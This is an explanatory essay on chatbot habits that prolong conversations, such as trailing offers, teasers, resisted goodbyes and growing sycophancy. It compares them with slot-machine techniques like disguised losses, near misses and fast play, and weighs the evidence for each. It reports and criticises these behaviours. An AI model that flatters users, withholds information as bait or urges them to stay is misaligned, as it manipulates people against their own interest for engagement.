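# How Chatbots Prolong Conversations, and the Comparison with Gambling Machines

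## What counts as prolonging a conversation, and how assistants are trained

A chatbot, or assistant, is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Chatbots often add something to their answers, such as an offer of further help or a hint at something left out. Critics argue that these additions keep people talking after they have what they came for, and many compare chatbots to gambling machines.

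Suppose someone with a British cookbook and an American oven asks a chatbot what 180 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit. The reply gives 356 and adds that American recipes usually round this to 350. The person can now set the oven, but the reply ends with the question "Would you like me to convert the rest of the recipe?"

That line is a trailing offer, meaning an unrequested offer or question at the end of an answer that was already complete. The habit is mild, and many users gladly accept these offers. If the line had been "There's one oven mistake that ruins most sponge cakes. Want to know what it is?", it would be an open loop, which raises something and leaves it unfinished so that the user has a reason to continue or return. It would also be a teaser, because it advertises information that the chatbot could have given in the same reply. In some open loops, the chatbot withholds nothing,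 and the unfinished matter is something in the user's own life. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes people who use AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. When one participant left for school, his companion would ask to hear that evening how his day went.

If the oven conversation continued, the chatbot might call the questions excellent by the third reply and praise the user's instinct for baking by the sixth, though the questions were no cleverer than before. This rising enthusiasm overlaps with sycophancy, the researchers' word for agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Its distinguishing feature is that the praise grows as the conversation gets longer.

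A resisted goodbye is a farewell that a chatbot answers with a message encouraging the user to stay. For example, a user types "Thanks, that's everything, bye", and the chatbot replies, "Leaving already? We hadn't even got to the icing." *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines this behaviour in companion apps. The menus around a chatbot can also discourage users from leaving. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) quote the account-deletion notice of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. The notice listed "the love that we shared, likes, messages, posts" among the things a departing user would lose.

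Closure, the opposite of prolonging a conversation, means letting it end once the user has what they asked for or says goodbye. In the oven example, closure would have meant stopping after the answer, 350. A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it, and any turns past the point of closure are excess turns.

### When the user already has what they came for

A prolonging habit is a recurring feature of a chatbot's replies that makes a user who already has what they came for more likely to carry on or come back. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notion, the engagement hook, for tactics that extend a conversation "beyond what users actually asked for". Its checklist includes cliffhangers, open loops, an affectionate sign-off after a purely factual question, and remarks that make the user feel guilty for having been away. An engagement hook is a somewhat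 wider notion than a prolonging habit because it includes anything that fosters emotional dependency. Friendly chatter doesn't count if the user explicitly asked for a chatty friend. This exception is sensible, since somebody who opened the app for company does not have what they came for after one reply.

Clarifying questions can look like prolonging, but usually aren't. One workable test is whether different answers would lead to different advice. "Is it a fan oven?" passes when someone asks for a baking temperature, because a fan oven generally needs about 20 degrees Celsius less than a conventional one. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) includes some clear examples, such as a chatbot asking someone with a rash about symptoms and learning that it itches painfully. Questions like this add turns before the user has an answer worth acting on. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets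 out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", which is much narrower than asking whenever a question is possible.

The other is the long answer, which takes time to read but doesn't call for another message. A reply that covers fan ovens and gas marks unprompted may save the user two more questions. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) groups overly verbose replies and excessive follow-up questions as "Interaction Padding". It is better to separate them here, because a bloated answer can be bad without prolonging the conversation.

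The offer to convert the rest of the recipe is a harder case. The user asked for a single number but presumably wanted to bake a cake. Askell and colleagues distinguish a person's immediate desires from their final goals. They give the example of a programmer who asks for help with one bug but probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. By that reasoning, the recipe offer is defensible, and the chatbot has to ask because it has not seen the recipe. The same reasoning does not excuse the sponge-cake teaser, because the chatbot could have explained the mistake in one sentence.

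The line is even harder to draw with companions. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told his companion that he felt a bit down, talked about it, and said that her words had made him feel better. The companion then asked him to say more about how he was feeling now. That looks like pushing past a natural stopping point, but only he could know whether he was done. Askell and colleagues offer a criterion that helps a little. They write that reliance on an assistant is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they bring and not out of compulsion. This is a reasonable standard for judging extra turns, but it is hard to apply from a transcript, which doesn't record what the user thought later.

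### Existence, effect and intent

Complaints about these habits tend to conflate three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that chatbots have the habit, that the habit makes people stay longer, and that someone intended it to.

Anyone can show that a chatbot habitually ends its answers with an offer by collecting complete answers and counting how many do. Showing that the habit lengthens use requires a comparison between similar users who do and don't get the extra line. Long conversations full of trailing offers prove little by themselves, since a person who was going to talk for an hour anyway will see more of them. The terms "trailing offer" and "open loop" describe wording, even if every user ignores it, and calling that wording "prolonging" is a further claim about its effect.

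Intent depends on what people at a company knew and chose, which they occasionally write down. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) presents a shopping assistant whose developers set out to increase engagement, which they defined as the average number of rounds of interaction in a session. The answers to the assistant's questions were also supposed to improve its recommendations, so the developers' wish for longer conversations doesn't show that the added turns were worthless. Worthless turns also don't show that anyone wanted a longer conversation. Character.AI's deletion notice is a simpler case, because someone presumably wrote or approved it. Nobody writes or approves each line that a language model generates, and a line that prolongs a conversation may result from training that nobody aimed at conversation length.

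The phrase "dark pattern" appears often in writing about chatbots. It comes from interface design and means a design that steers users toward something they did not intend, to the provider's benefit. A hidden opt-out is a typical example. Older definitions generally assume that the designer intended this effect. Shi and colleagues apply the term to chatbots without that assumption. Their definition covers manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent", because outsiders often cannot tell which kind they are seeing. This makes it possible to catalogue the strategies. Calling a chatbot's habit a dark pattern in this sense leaves open whether anyone intended it, which readers can easily miss because the phrase sounds like an accusation.

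### How developers make an assistant

The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict which piece of a word comes next. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is poor at answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) has Llama 3.1 405B Base continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then a senator from Arizona, and soon moves on to plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. A model therefore learns where to end an answer partly after pretraining.

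The model learns some of this in fine-tuning, when developers continue training it to predict the next piece of text, but on example conversations in which a question gets a good reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". The model learns to imitate the examples, so if many of them end with an offer of further help, it would probably end its own replies that way too. Because older models write some of the examples, the habit could pass from one generation to the next without anyone intending it.

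Then comes preference training, which adjusts the model toward replies that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. In the version that Lambert treats as canonical, it works like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and judges mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It learns to give any reply a single number, a prediction of how well the judges would like it (a standard formula links the choices to the scores).
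3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Developers repeat this many times.

Fine-tuning shows the model particular words to imitate, while preference training indicates only that one whole reply is better than another. Lambert regards preference training as mostly about style, and credits it with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect of chatbots. A closing line is also a matter of style, so preference training is a natural place to look for the origin of the habits. Lambert also stresses that the score is at best a stand-in for what developers want, so a model can become very good at earning it in ways they would not have chosen.

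The developer decides what the score measures. OpenAI says it considers several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them, and that the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. A company could also add a continuation signal, which records whether the user sent another message after a reply. Rewarding continuation is very different from rewarding approval, but one of the main questions about these habits is whether both can produce similar closing lines.

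A newer stage trains the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and rewards it when a check confirms its answer. Lambert describes this stage as a way to raise ability in those domains. If the check covers only the final answer, it neither rewards nor punishes an offer of further help after the answer, so this stage seems a less likely source of the habits.

After training, the company that builds a product around the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to assume that the user may not be able to see it. A system prompt can set a tone or forbid a topic, and it could also require every reply to end with a question. Changing it requires no retraining. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, OpenAI changed the system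 prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the behaviour, while returning to the earlier model took around 24 hours. The same model can therefore behave differently in two products, and a user who notices a habit in one of them cannot tell from the replies alone whether it came from training or from the system prompt.

### What companies measure

Before releasing a new version, companies commonly run an A/B test, in which they give some users the old version and others the new one, then compare what the two groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups is probably due to the change. Claims about a change's effect require this kind of comparison, and the companies are best placed to make it. OpenAI says that in such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and usage patterns.

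The main usage patterns are engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or days. Retention is the share of users who are still using it after a given time. For example, if 1,000 people sign up in March and 400 are active a month later, one-month retention is 40%. Both matter commercially. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, an article for the marketing trade, cites the analyst Benedict Evans, who called ChatGPT's usage "a mile wide but an inch deep" based on figures indicating that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. The article argues that better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers.

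Neither number distinguishes useful messages from excess ones. If one version of a chatbot answers the oven question in one message and another takes three, the second has triple the messages per conversation but is no more helpful. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, since a user who tires of being asked for one more message may send several today and stop using the chatbot by next month.

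Gambling machines are the usual comparison because the gambling industry has long tracked a similar quantity, "time on device" (how long a player stays at a machine), and has well-documented techniques for increasing it. Critics also point to the uncertainty, since a user who accepts a teaser does not know whether the next reply will be worth having, much as a player does not know what the next spin will bring.

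## How gambling machines keep people playing

The best-known account of time on device is *Addiction by Design* (2012), by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll. She did fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas for the book, interviewing people who gambled on machines every day and the executives, engineers and mathematicians behind the machines. KQED's *What Slot Machines and Apps Have in Common* describes how she later noticed some of the same features in phone apps.

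Most gambling machines are slot machines. The player places a bet, presses a button and watches columns of symbols spin on a screen, and certain lines of matching symbols pay money. Slot machines bring in about 63% of Nevada's casino revenue, according to *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017).

Schüll found that the heaviest players were playing to stay in what they call the machine zone, rather than to win. In this trancelike state, daily worries, other people and even their own bodies fade from attention. Some had played for 24 or even 48 hours straight. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's review of Schüll's book, describes some players who disliked winning because it broke their rhythm, and some who jammed an object into the button so that the machine would keep spinning without them. It also describes a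 woman called Sharon who spent four days in a casino trying to lose all her money, went home to sleep, found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those too. People in the industry call playing until the money runs out "playing to extinction".

The industry profits from keeping players in the zone. Schüll describes how casinos and manufacturers work on the games' mathematics, seats, lighting, payment systems and player tracking to increase time on device. Her interviews are good evidence of what designers were trying to do and how addicted gamblers experience the result. They are weaker evidence of how much any one feature lengthens play, because modern machines combine most of these features. Experiments that tried to separate the features' effects have had mixed results.

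### Why a machine might take money slowly

The house edge is the share of each bet that the casino keeps on average. Suppose a player brings $100 and bets $1 a spin on a machine with a 10% edge. The player loses an average of 10 cents a spin, so the money lasts 1,000 spins on average. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) gives the pace of real play as one spin every three to six seconds. At six seconds a spin, or 600 spins an hour, 1,000 spins take 100 minutes. With a 5% edge, the same $100 lasts an average of 2,000 spins, or 200 minutes.

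The player who brings $100 to the 10% machine bets $1,000 in total, because they keep betting their winnings. This is how a 10% edge can take all of someone's money. A few lucky players who last unusually long raise the average to 1,000 spins, so most players would go broke sooner.

A casino can make more money with the lower edge if it keeps people who would otherwise leave early. On the 10% machine a player loses $60 an hour on average, so someone who finds that unpleasant and quits after half an hour loses $30. If the 5% machine, at $30 an hour, keeps the same person for an hour and a half, the casino makes $45. Halving the edge raises the casino's takings whenever it more than doubles the time people play, and a player who had a longer evening for the money may also be more willing to return. However, if a player stays until the money is gone, the casino gets $100 either way, and the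 5% machine occupies a seat for twice as long.

The casino's expected takings equal the bet multiplied by the house edge, the spins per hour and the hours played. Faster spins therefore use up a player's money sooner, which tends to shorten the session. At $1 a spin and three seconds per spin, a machine with a 5% edge takes $60 an hour on average, so $100 lasts about 100 minutes. Faster spins can lengthen a session only if the player puts in more money, makes smaller bets, or would otherwise have stopped with money left.

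### Unpredictable rewards and frequent small payouts

The usual explanation of why people keep pressing the button comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied animals that pressed levers for food. Under a fixed-ratio schedule, the food arrives after a set number of presses, say every fifth one. Under a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies unpredictably around an average, so the animal might need two presses, then nine, then four. Variable-ratio schedules produce fast, steady pressing, and animals trained on them tend to keep pressing long after the food stops. One explanation is that an animal on the fixed schedule can tell by the sixth unrewarded press that something has changed, while an animal on the variable schedule has often gone that long without food before. *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design* quotes Skinner's remark from the 1950s that the power of these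 schedules "has long been known to the proprietors of gambling establishments".

Slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, a close relative of the variable-ratio schedule (*Post-reinforcement pauses during slot machine gambling are moderated by immersion*, 2024). Every spin has the same chance of winning, whatever came before, so a machine is never "due" to pay.

Designers can still choose how often the machine pays something. Older machines had one winning line across the middle. On newer ones, players can bet on many lines at once, including zigzags across the screen, and each line is in effect a separate bet. Dixon and colleagues used a freedom-of-information request to get the design documents for the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, and worked through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes.

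| Lines played | Payout at least as large as the bet | Payout smaller than the bet | No payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A player who bets on one line of a fifteen-line slot machine gets something back about once in twenty spins, compared with about once in three when betting on all fifteen. The chance of ten spins in a row without a payout falls from 59% to about 2%, so the player rarely has the kind of dry spell in which people think about stopping. But betting on all fifteen lines costs fifteen times as much per spin at the same stake per line, and more than half of the payouts are smaller than the total bet.

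### Losses disguised as wins

When a Lobstermania player bets 75 credits and gets 25 back, the screen outlines the matching symbols, a counter runs up to 25 and the machine chimes. At 5 cents a credit, the player has lost $2.50. This is a loss disguised as a win. A spin that pays nothing ends in silence. At least some people in the industry understood the appeal of disguised losses. Randy Adams of the manufacturer Anchor Gaming told Schüll that the perception is "that you're winning all the time, when you're really not".

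Dixon and colleagues tested whether the body reacts to disguised losses as it does to wins. Students who had not played casino slots in the past year played a real Lobstermania machine at $3.75 a spin while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises with the slight sweating that accompanies excitement. Among the 40 students with usable readings, disguised losses and real wins produced similar responses, both larger than the responses to plain losses. The type of outcome accounted for about 8% of the variation. Heart rate, however, slowed noticeably more after real wins than after either kind of loss. The students were playing with the researchers' money and could not choose how long to play, so the experiment tested excitement but not persistence.

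Players also overestimate how often they win. *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013), a press article reposted by the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling, reports a related experiment in which people won 28 times on average but estimated 33 wins when they played without sound and 36 with it. Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of near misses and disguised losses, and found five in which disguised losses inflated people's estimates of how often they had won. The sounds seem to be part of the cause. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour* (2020), Scarfe, Stange and Dixon played a negative sound after both disguised and plain losses, and players' pauses after disguised losses became more like their pauses after plain ones.

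*An empirical real-world study of losses disguised as wins* (2016) has the largest dataset on whether any of this makes people play for longer, covering 2,035,339 bets that 8,636 people made on one day. People were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after a plain one, and most likely to continue after a real win. The data come from real gamblers in their usual settings, which is a great strength. But the result only covers whether people made one more bet. A disguised loss also leaves the player with more credit than a plain loss, which could by itself make another bet more likely.

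Graydon, Dixon and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Gambling despite financial loss*. They randomly assigned 132 experienced gamblers to play 100 spins on a game with few, a moderate number of, or many disguised losses. Then, without telling the players, they started a losing streak and counted how many more spins each person chose to play. Gamblers at higher risk of a gambling problem kept playing longest after the moderate version. Those without gambling problems kept playing longest after the version with few disguised losses, the opposite of what one would expect if disguised losses kept everyone playing. The higher-risk group had only 24 people across the three versions, so its result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

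Disguised losses remain common despite efforts to remove them. Regulations in Britain forbid online slots from celebrating a return no larger than the stake. Myles, Bennett and Newall (2026), in *Cue the sad trombone*, placed 1,904 bets on 26 popular online slots there and still heard sounds associated with winning after a disguised loss in 17 of them.

### Near misses

On a slot machine that pays for three cherries, a near miss is cherry, cherry, lemon. A player can learn nothing useful from it, unlike from a near miss in basketball, which can help a player judge the throw. A random number generator determines the slot machine's result when the player presses the button, and the spinning only displays it.

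Designers can make near misses more common than the reels suggest. A computerised machine matches each random number to a position on the reels, and the designer can assign many more numbers to some positions than to others. If the blank spaces directly above and below the jackpot symbol get extra numbers, the symbol will often stop just off the winning line. According to Astral Codex Ten, three reels with 22 equally likely symbols each would produce a given jackpot about once in 10,000 spins, but this kind of weighting can reduce the odds to one in 20 million without changing what the player sees.

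Skinner thought in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot would encourage people to play on, at no cost to the owner. There is decent evidence for part of this. *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024) reports a series of online experiments, each with 148 to 172 people and predictions registered in advance. After near misses, people said they were keener to continue, started the next spin sooner, and bet more than after other losses. The researchers had expected near misses to feel worse than ordinary losses, but people twice rated them as more pleasant. None of the experiments measured how long people kept playing.

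The evidence on session length is much weaker. Barton and colleagues found three studies in which near misses were associated with longer sessions and three in which they made no difference to the number of plays. They still describe a "consistent finding" that machines with near misses "encourage or extend play". Nine studies of motivation or persistence give some support to the claim that near misses encourage play, but an even split among the other studies is a poor basis for saying that they extend it.

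Two of the three positive results look weak. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) re-examines the most-cited experiments. In one, by Kassinove and Schare, different groups saw near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, and then both wins and near misses stopped. The groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins, respectively. The 30% group played most, but the differences between individuals within each group were larger than the averages, so a few persistent players could have produced the result. In another experiment, by Côté and colleagues, people who continued to see near misses after the wins stopped did play for longer. But earlier in the experiment, a near miss had come before every win, so that a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. This gave participants a good reason to continue that players at a real machine don't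 have.

Attempts to replicate the effect of near misses on play have mostly failed. Pisklak and colleagues describe two attempts by Reid that found no significant effects, and three experiments by Ghezzi and colleagues, only one of which found that the frequency of near misses had an effect. In that experiment, a rate of 66% was the most effective. Sundali and colleagues examined records of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino and found no sign that near misses led to longer play or more bets.

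Pisklak and colleagues also ran their own tests on pigeons and students. The students paid 5 cents a click to light up three circles from left to right, and won 40 cents if all three turned red. The wins stopped after 300 clicks, and 178 of the 296 students played on past that point. One group then saw more near misses, in which the first two circles were red, and the other saw more "far misses", in which only the last two were red. The type of miss made no significant difference to how long the students kept playing, and the estimated effect was small (f = 0.11, where 0.25 counts as medium). Eight pigeons pecked somewhat less with near misses in one version of the test and somewhat more in another, but neither difference was significant.

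These results do not rule out a small effect, since the researchers had planned the student experiment to detect a medium one. In a further experiment, even a light that had reliably signalled food did not keep pigeons pecking once the food stopped. Counting responses after the wins end may therefore be an insensitive test. If so, the null results are weaker evidence against the near-miss effect than they seem, and the older positive results are harder to trust.

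Near misses probably affect the next few seconds of play, but nobody has convincingly shown that they make sessions longer. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* (2019), Pisklak points out that casinos still have plenty of other ways to keep people gambling.

### Speed of play

According to Astral Codex Ten, replacing levers and mechanical reels with buttons and screens made games three to four times faster, and the manufacturer Bally aimed for 3.5 seconds a game. The player sees one result and can start the next spin almost at once. This faster rhythm reportedly draws people into the zone and leaves them less time to reconsider. Schüll, citing the industry's own research, says that people who play faster also play longer.

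Published experiments support the first claim better than the second. In *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, Harris, Gous and colleagues (2020) had 50 regular gamblers without gambling problems play a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. The players had to hold back a button press whenever a certain colour appeared, and were significantly worse at this at the faster speeds. Nottingham Trent University's *High-speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020) reports that the players did not notice this and felt in control throughout. The experiment did not test whether faster play also makes it harder to stop gambling.

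Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, reviewed nine experiments and two qualitative studies. They concluded that people generally find faster games more exciting and tend to place more bets and play for longer, though the results on behaviour were inconsistent. But in the largest experiment they reviewed, Sharpe and colleagues altered machines in Australian gambling venues, observed 779 gamblers, and found that whether a spin took 3.5 or 5 seconds made no significant difference to how long people played, how many bets they placed or how much they lost. People limited to a maximum bet of $1 did play for less time and lose less. The gamblers may have been more careful because researchers were watching them.

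The most striking result suggesting that faster spins prolong play comes from a small Danish experiment by Linnet and colleagues, with 15 pathological gamblers and 15 people without a gambling problem. On a machine with two-second spins, nine of the pathological gamblers (60%) played until someone told them to stop, compared with one of the others (7%). With three-second spins, the figures were six (40%) and three (20%). The researchers could not control how much each machine paid out.

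Much larger changes in speed do seem to matter. In *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2023) slowed an online roulette game to one spin a minute for some of their 1,002 players. Those players gambled less overall because they made fewer spins and did not compensate with bigger bets. But a minute is much longer than a slot machine game, so the experiment provides little evidence about the difference between three seconds and five. In *An initial investigation of individual rate-of-play preferences*, the speeds preferred by 72 regular gamblers ranged from under half a second to over seven seconds a game, and the preference was unrelated to the severity of any gambling problem.

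### Credit, seating and loyalty cards

Some techniques remove occasions to stop. A player using coins has to reach for each one and eventually runs out. Banknote readers and player cards replaced coins with a running balance on the screen, and a "repeat bet" button replaced the lever. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* suggests that such a simple, repetitive action could easily become a habit. On some machines, the player doesn't even have to press the button, and a session has no built-in end except an empty balance.

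Few experiments have isolated this feature. In the Australian venues, Sharpe and colleagues also limited the size of the banknotes that machines would take, with no clear benefit. Harris and Griffiths mention experiments by Corr and Thompson in which a forced five-second pause between bets removed the usual difference in persistence between problem gamblers and others. The pause may have given people a chance to reconsider, or it may have made the game less fun.

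A slot machine has one seat and needs no dealer or opponents. Schüll argues that this solitude removes social cues to stop, such as a friend who wants to leave. She also found that the most devoted players liked machines in sheltered corners. The idea is plausible, but her evidence is mainly observation and interviews. The most relevant large dataset does not obviously support it. *Does Individual Gambling Behavior Vary across Gambling Venues* uses a year of records from 93,034 people who played machines in Norwegian shops, hotels and pubs. People placed more bets and spent more time and money per session in places with two or more machines than in those with only one. However, the number of machines is an imperfect measure of solitude, since a person can be alone in a row of machines and someone at a pub's only machine may have people waiting behind them.

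The Norwegian records also show how precisely an operator can measure time on device. Every player there must use a personal card, and a session starts when the player inserts the card and ends when they remove it. For each session, the national gambling company records the time, the number of bets, the money spent and the net result. Casinos elsewhere collect similar data through loyalty cards, which players choose to use in return for rewards.

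With such data, a casino can time its rewards. Staff who see that someone is on a bad streak may offer a free breakfast, hoping to reach the player before they decide to leave. Schüll heard that this can backfire because a player deep in the zone resents the interruption. She also reported that some manufacturers were exploring machines that would detect a player's "pain point" and make the results less volatile without changing the overall payback. Her reporting doesn't establish that such machines reached casino floors or that they would have worked.

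### The industry's reply

In a statement that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade body, says the problem lies "within the individuals" who gamble, not in the machines. The industry says that only about 1% of the population has a severe gambling addiction and that most people play without harm. It argues that if the machines were as powerful as critics claim, far more players would be unable to stop.

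The experiments lend this some support. In the Danish study, 14 of the 15 people without a gambling problem stopped voluntarily even at the fastest speed, and in Graydon and colleagues' experiment the same games affected people with and without gambling problems differently. Vulnerability clearly varies from person to person. People also choose how they gamble. Barton and colleagues note that machine gamblers seek treatment sooner after starting than other gamblers do, which seems to implicate the machines. But they also note that machines seem to attract more people with depression, who might have got into trouble quickly with any game.

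But the 1% figure is a share of the whole population, including people who never gamble, and it doesn't measure how much of casinos' revenue comes from problem gamblers. Christopher Caldwell, reviewing Schüll's book in the *Financial Times*, wrote that addicts and problem gamblers account for roughly half of casino gambling's revenue in some places. A casino can therefore profit a great deal from a feature that has no effect on most of its customers.

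The product matters even when the gambler is vulnerable. Schüll places addiction in the interaction between gambler and machine. Similarly, Field and Gaskell (2025) argue in *Reducing gambling harm requires a balanced focus* that the leading models of gambling addiction overemphasise the characteristics of gamblers and largely neglect the design of the games. Manufacturers can't change a gambler's temperament, but they can change how fast the reels spin and whether the machine plays a cheerful sound after a loss.

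## Follow-up offers and questions at the end of answers

A spin on a slot machine leads only to another spin, whereas a chatbot often gives the user everything they asked for before adding a follow-up offer or question. This addition can be a nuisance, depending on what it contains.

### Five kinds of ending

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write an email telling the landlord that the boiler has broken. The chatbot writes a good email and follows it with an offer or question. One way to sort these offers and questions is by whether a tenant who ignored them would miss anything they had asked for.

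| Kind of ending | Example | What the tenant loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "I've assumed it broke on Monday. Is that right?" | Possibly a correct email |
| Offer of a new task | "Shall I draft a firmer letter in case he doesn't reply?" | Nothing they asked for |
| Offer to reformat | "Want a shorter version to send as a text?" | Nothing, if an email is what they wanted |
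| Question about feelings or plans | "How are you coping without heating?" | Nothing they asked for |
| Generic invitation | "Let me know if you need anything else!" | Nothing |

The clarifying question is the only one the tenant needs to read, because the email depends on the answer. The others are trailing offers, though if the landlord ignores the email, the firmer letter could turn out to be the chatbot's most useful suggestion.

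Chatbots sometimes offer to reformat an answer that didn't fulfill the original request. If the tenant had asked for a text message and the chatbot had written four paragraphs ending with "Want a shorter version?", it would have been offering what the tenant had already requested. The tenant would need another turn to get it.

A generic invitation to continue gives users no new information, since they already know they can send another message, and little reason to send one. Huang and colleagues nevertheless count "Feel free to reach out anytime" as an engagement hook, alongside cliffhangers, in the checklist they use in *EUDAIMONIA*. That seems harsh, since people end work emails with the same phrase. A question about feelings gives users more reason to reply, because ignoring a personal question can seem rude even when a machine has asked it.

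### "Chatbait"

A September 2025 report in The Atlantic brought the word "chatbait", modelled on "clickbait", to a wide audience. The magazine informally compared ChatGPT with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Such a comparison can show that the practice exists, but it can't reliably rank the products, because how a chatbot ends its answers may vary with the question, the version and the user's settings.

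Other outlets soon picked up the term. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* describes chatbots that push people to stay "in the conversation longer than you intended". One of its examples, "Want me to create a shorter summary?", is an offer to reformat. Two others, "Do you want me to draft a reply you can send?" and "Want me to check back tomorrow with an update?", propose new tasks, and the last would let the chatbot restart the conversation itself.

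The article calls all of this an engagement strategy and points out that longer conversations give developers more training data and better retention figures. Those are plausible motives, but the examples only show what chatbots write. The article offers no evidence that these lines keep people talking or that anyone designed them to.

The wording has since moved from questions towards statements. "Would you like me to turn that into a social media post?" becomes "If you want, I can turn that into a social media post." The statement may be easier to ignore because it doesn't call for an answer. But the offer is the same, so counting question marks would wrongly show a drop in follow-up offers.

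### The case for offering more

The best argument for these endings is that people often don't know what to ask. A tenant who has never heard of a legal deadline for boiler repairs can't ask when it expires. An offer is also shorter than the thing offered. If a chatbot attached a firmer letter to every email, all tenants would have to scroll past it, but they can read a one-line offer in a couple of seconds.

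Researchers were trying to produce such endings before critics named them. In *Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) treated it as a shortcoming that a conversation naturally ends once the user has the information, and they wanted replies that would keep it going. In their main example, a user asks who played Mantis in *Guardians of the Galaxy 2*. The plain reply names the actress, Pom Klementieff. One "proactive" version adds that she trained at a drama school in Paris, and the other asks, "Would you like to know where she received her dramatic training?"

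The researchers required a good follow-up question to be relevant and specific, so "Would you like to know more about her?" failed. It also had to offer the user information rather than ask for it. Crowdworkers then wrote 1,000 replies of each type, giving the researchers 2,000 examples to train and test models.

However, the approved question about drama school is a teaser. The chatbot could have named the school in the same reply, as the other version did, in about as many words. The study also provides little evidence that users benefit. One measure used a language model to play the user and scored how positive the simulated user's response was. In one example, the simulated user answers the drama-school question with "Wow, that's interesting! Thanks!", although the chatbot hasn't yet said anything about the school.

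*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models add useful help or filler after a user signals that a task is finished, and generic offers always fail. In one conversation, a user preparing an event installation says that the paperwork is final and that they will load the hatchback after work tomorrow. One reply wishes them a safe drive. Another suggests packing the car in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. The second reply passes because it uses a detail the user mentioned to provide help they hadn't requested.

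Of the 16 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, meeting this standard 37.2% of the time. Fourteen models met it less than 20% of the time. The researchers sorted 1,079 failures from eight models and found that 44% were generic closings and 45% repeated what the model had already delivered.

Harfi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies with and without the marking criteria for each conversation. Human raters preferred the replies written with the criteria in 80% of the 144 comparisons in which they had a preference. This is decent evidence that people value specific, relevant help. However, the criteria specified what to look for in each conversation, which a real assistant would have to work out alone. The raters were also judging invented conversations that belonged to somebody else, so they weren't trying to leave the conversation themselves. Harfi and colleagues say that the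 aim should be to learn when initiative is welcome, and that norms about unsolicited advice differ between cultures.

These results also support giving help more than offering it. The packing tip is already in the reply, so the user can read it and leave. If the chatbot had instead written "I have a tip for loading the car. Want to hear it?", the user would have needed another turn to get the same tip. An offer makes more sense when the help would be long, when the chatbot needs more information to provide it, or when many users wouldn't want it. The firmer letter to the landlord meets at least the first and last of these conditions, while a one-sentence fact about an actress meets none.

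### Do people like longer conversations?

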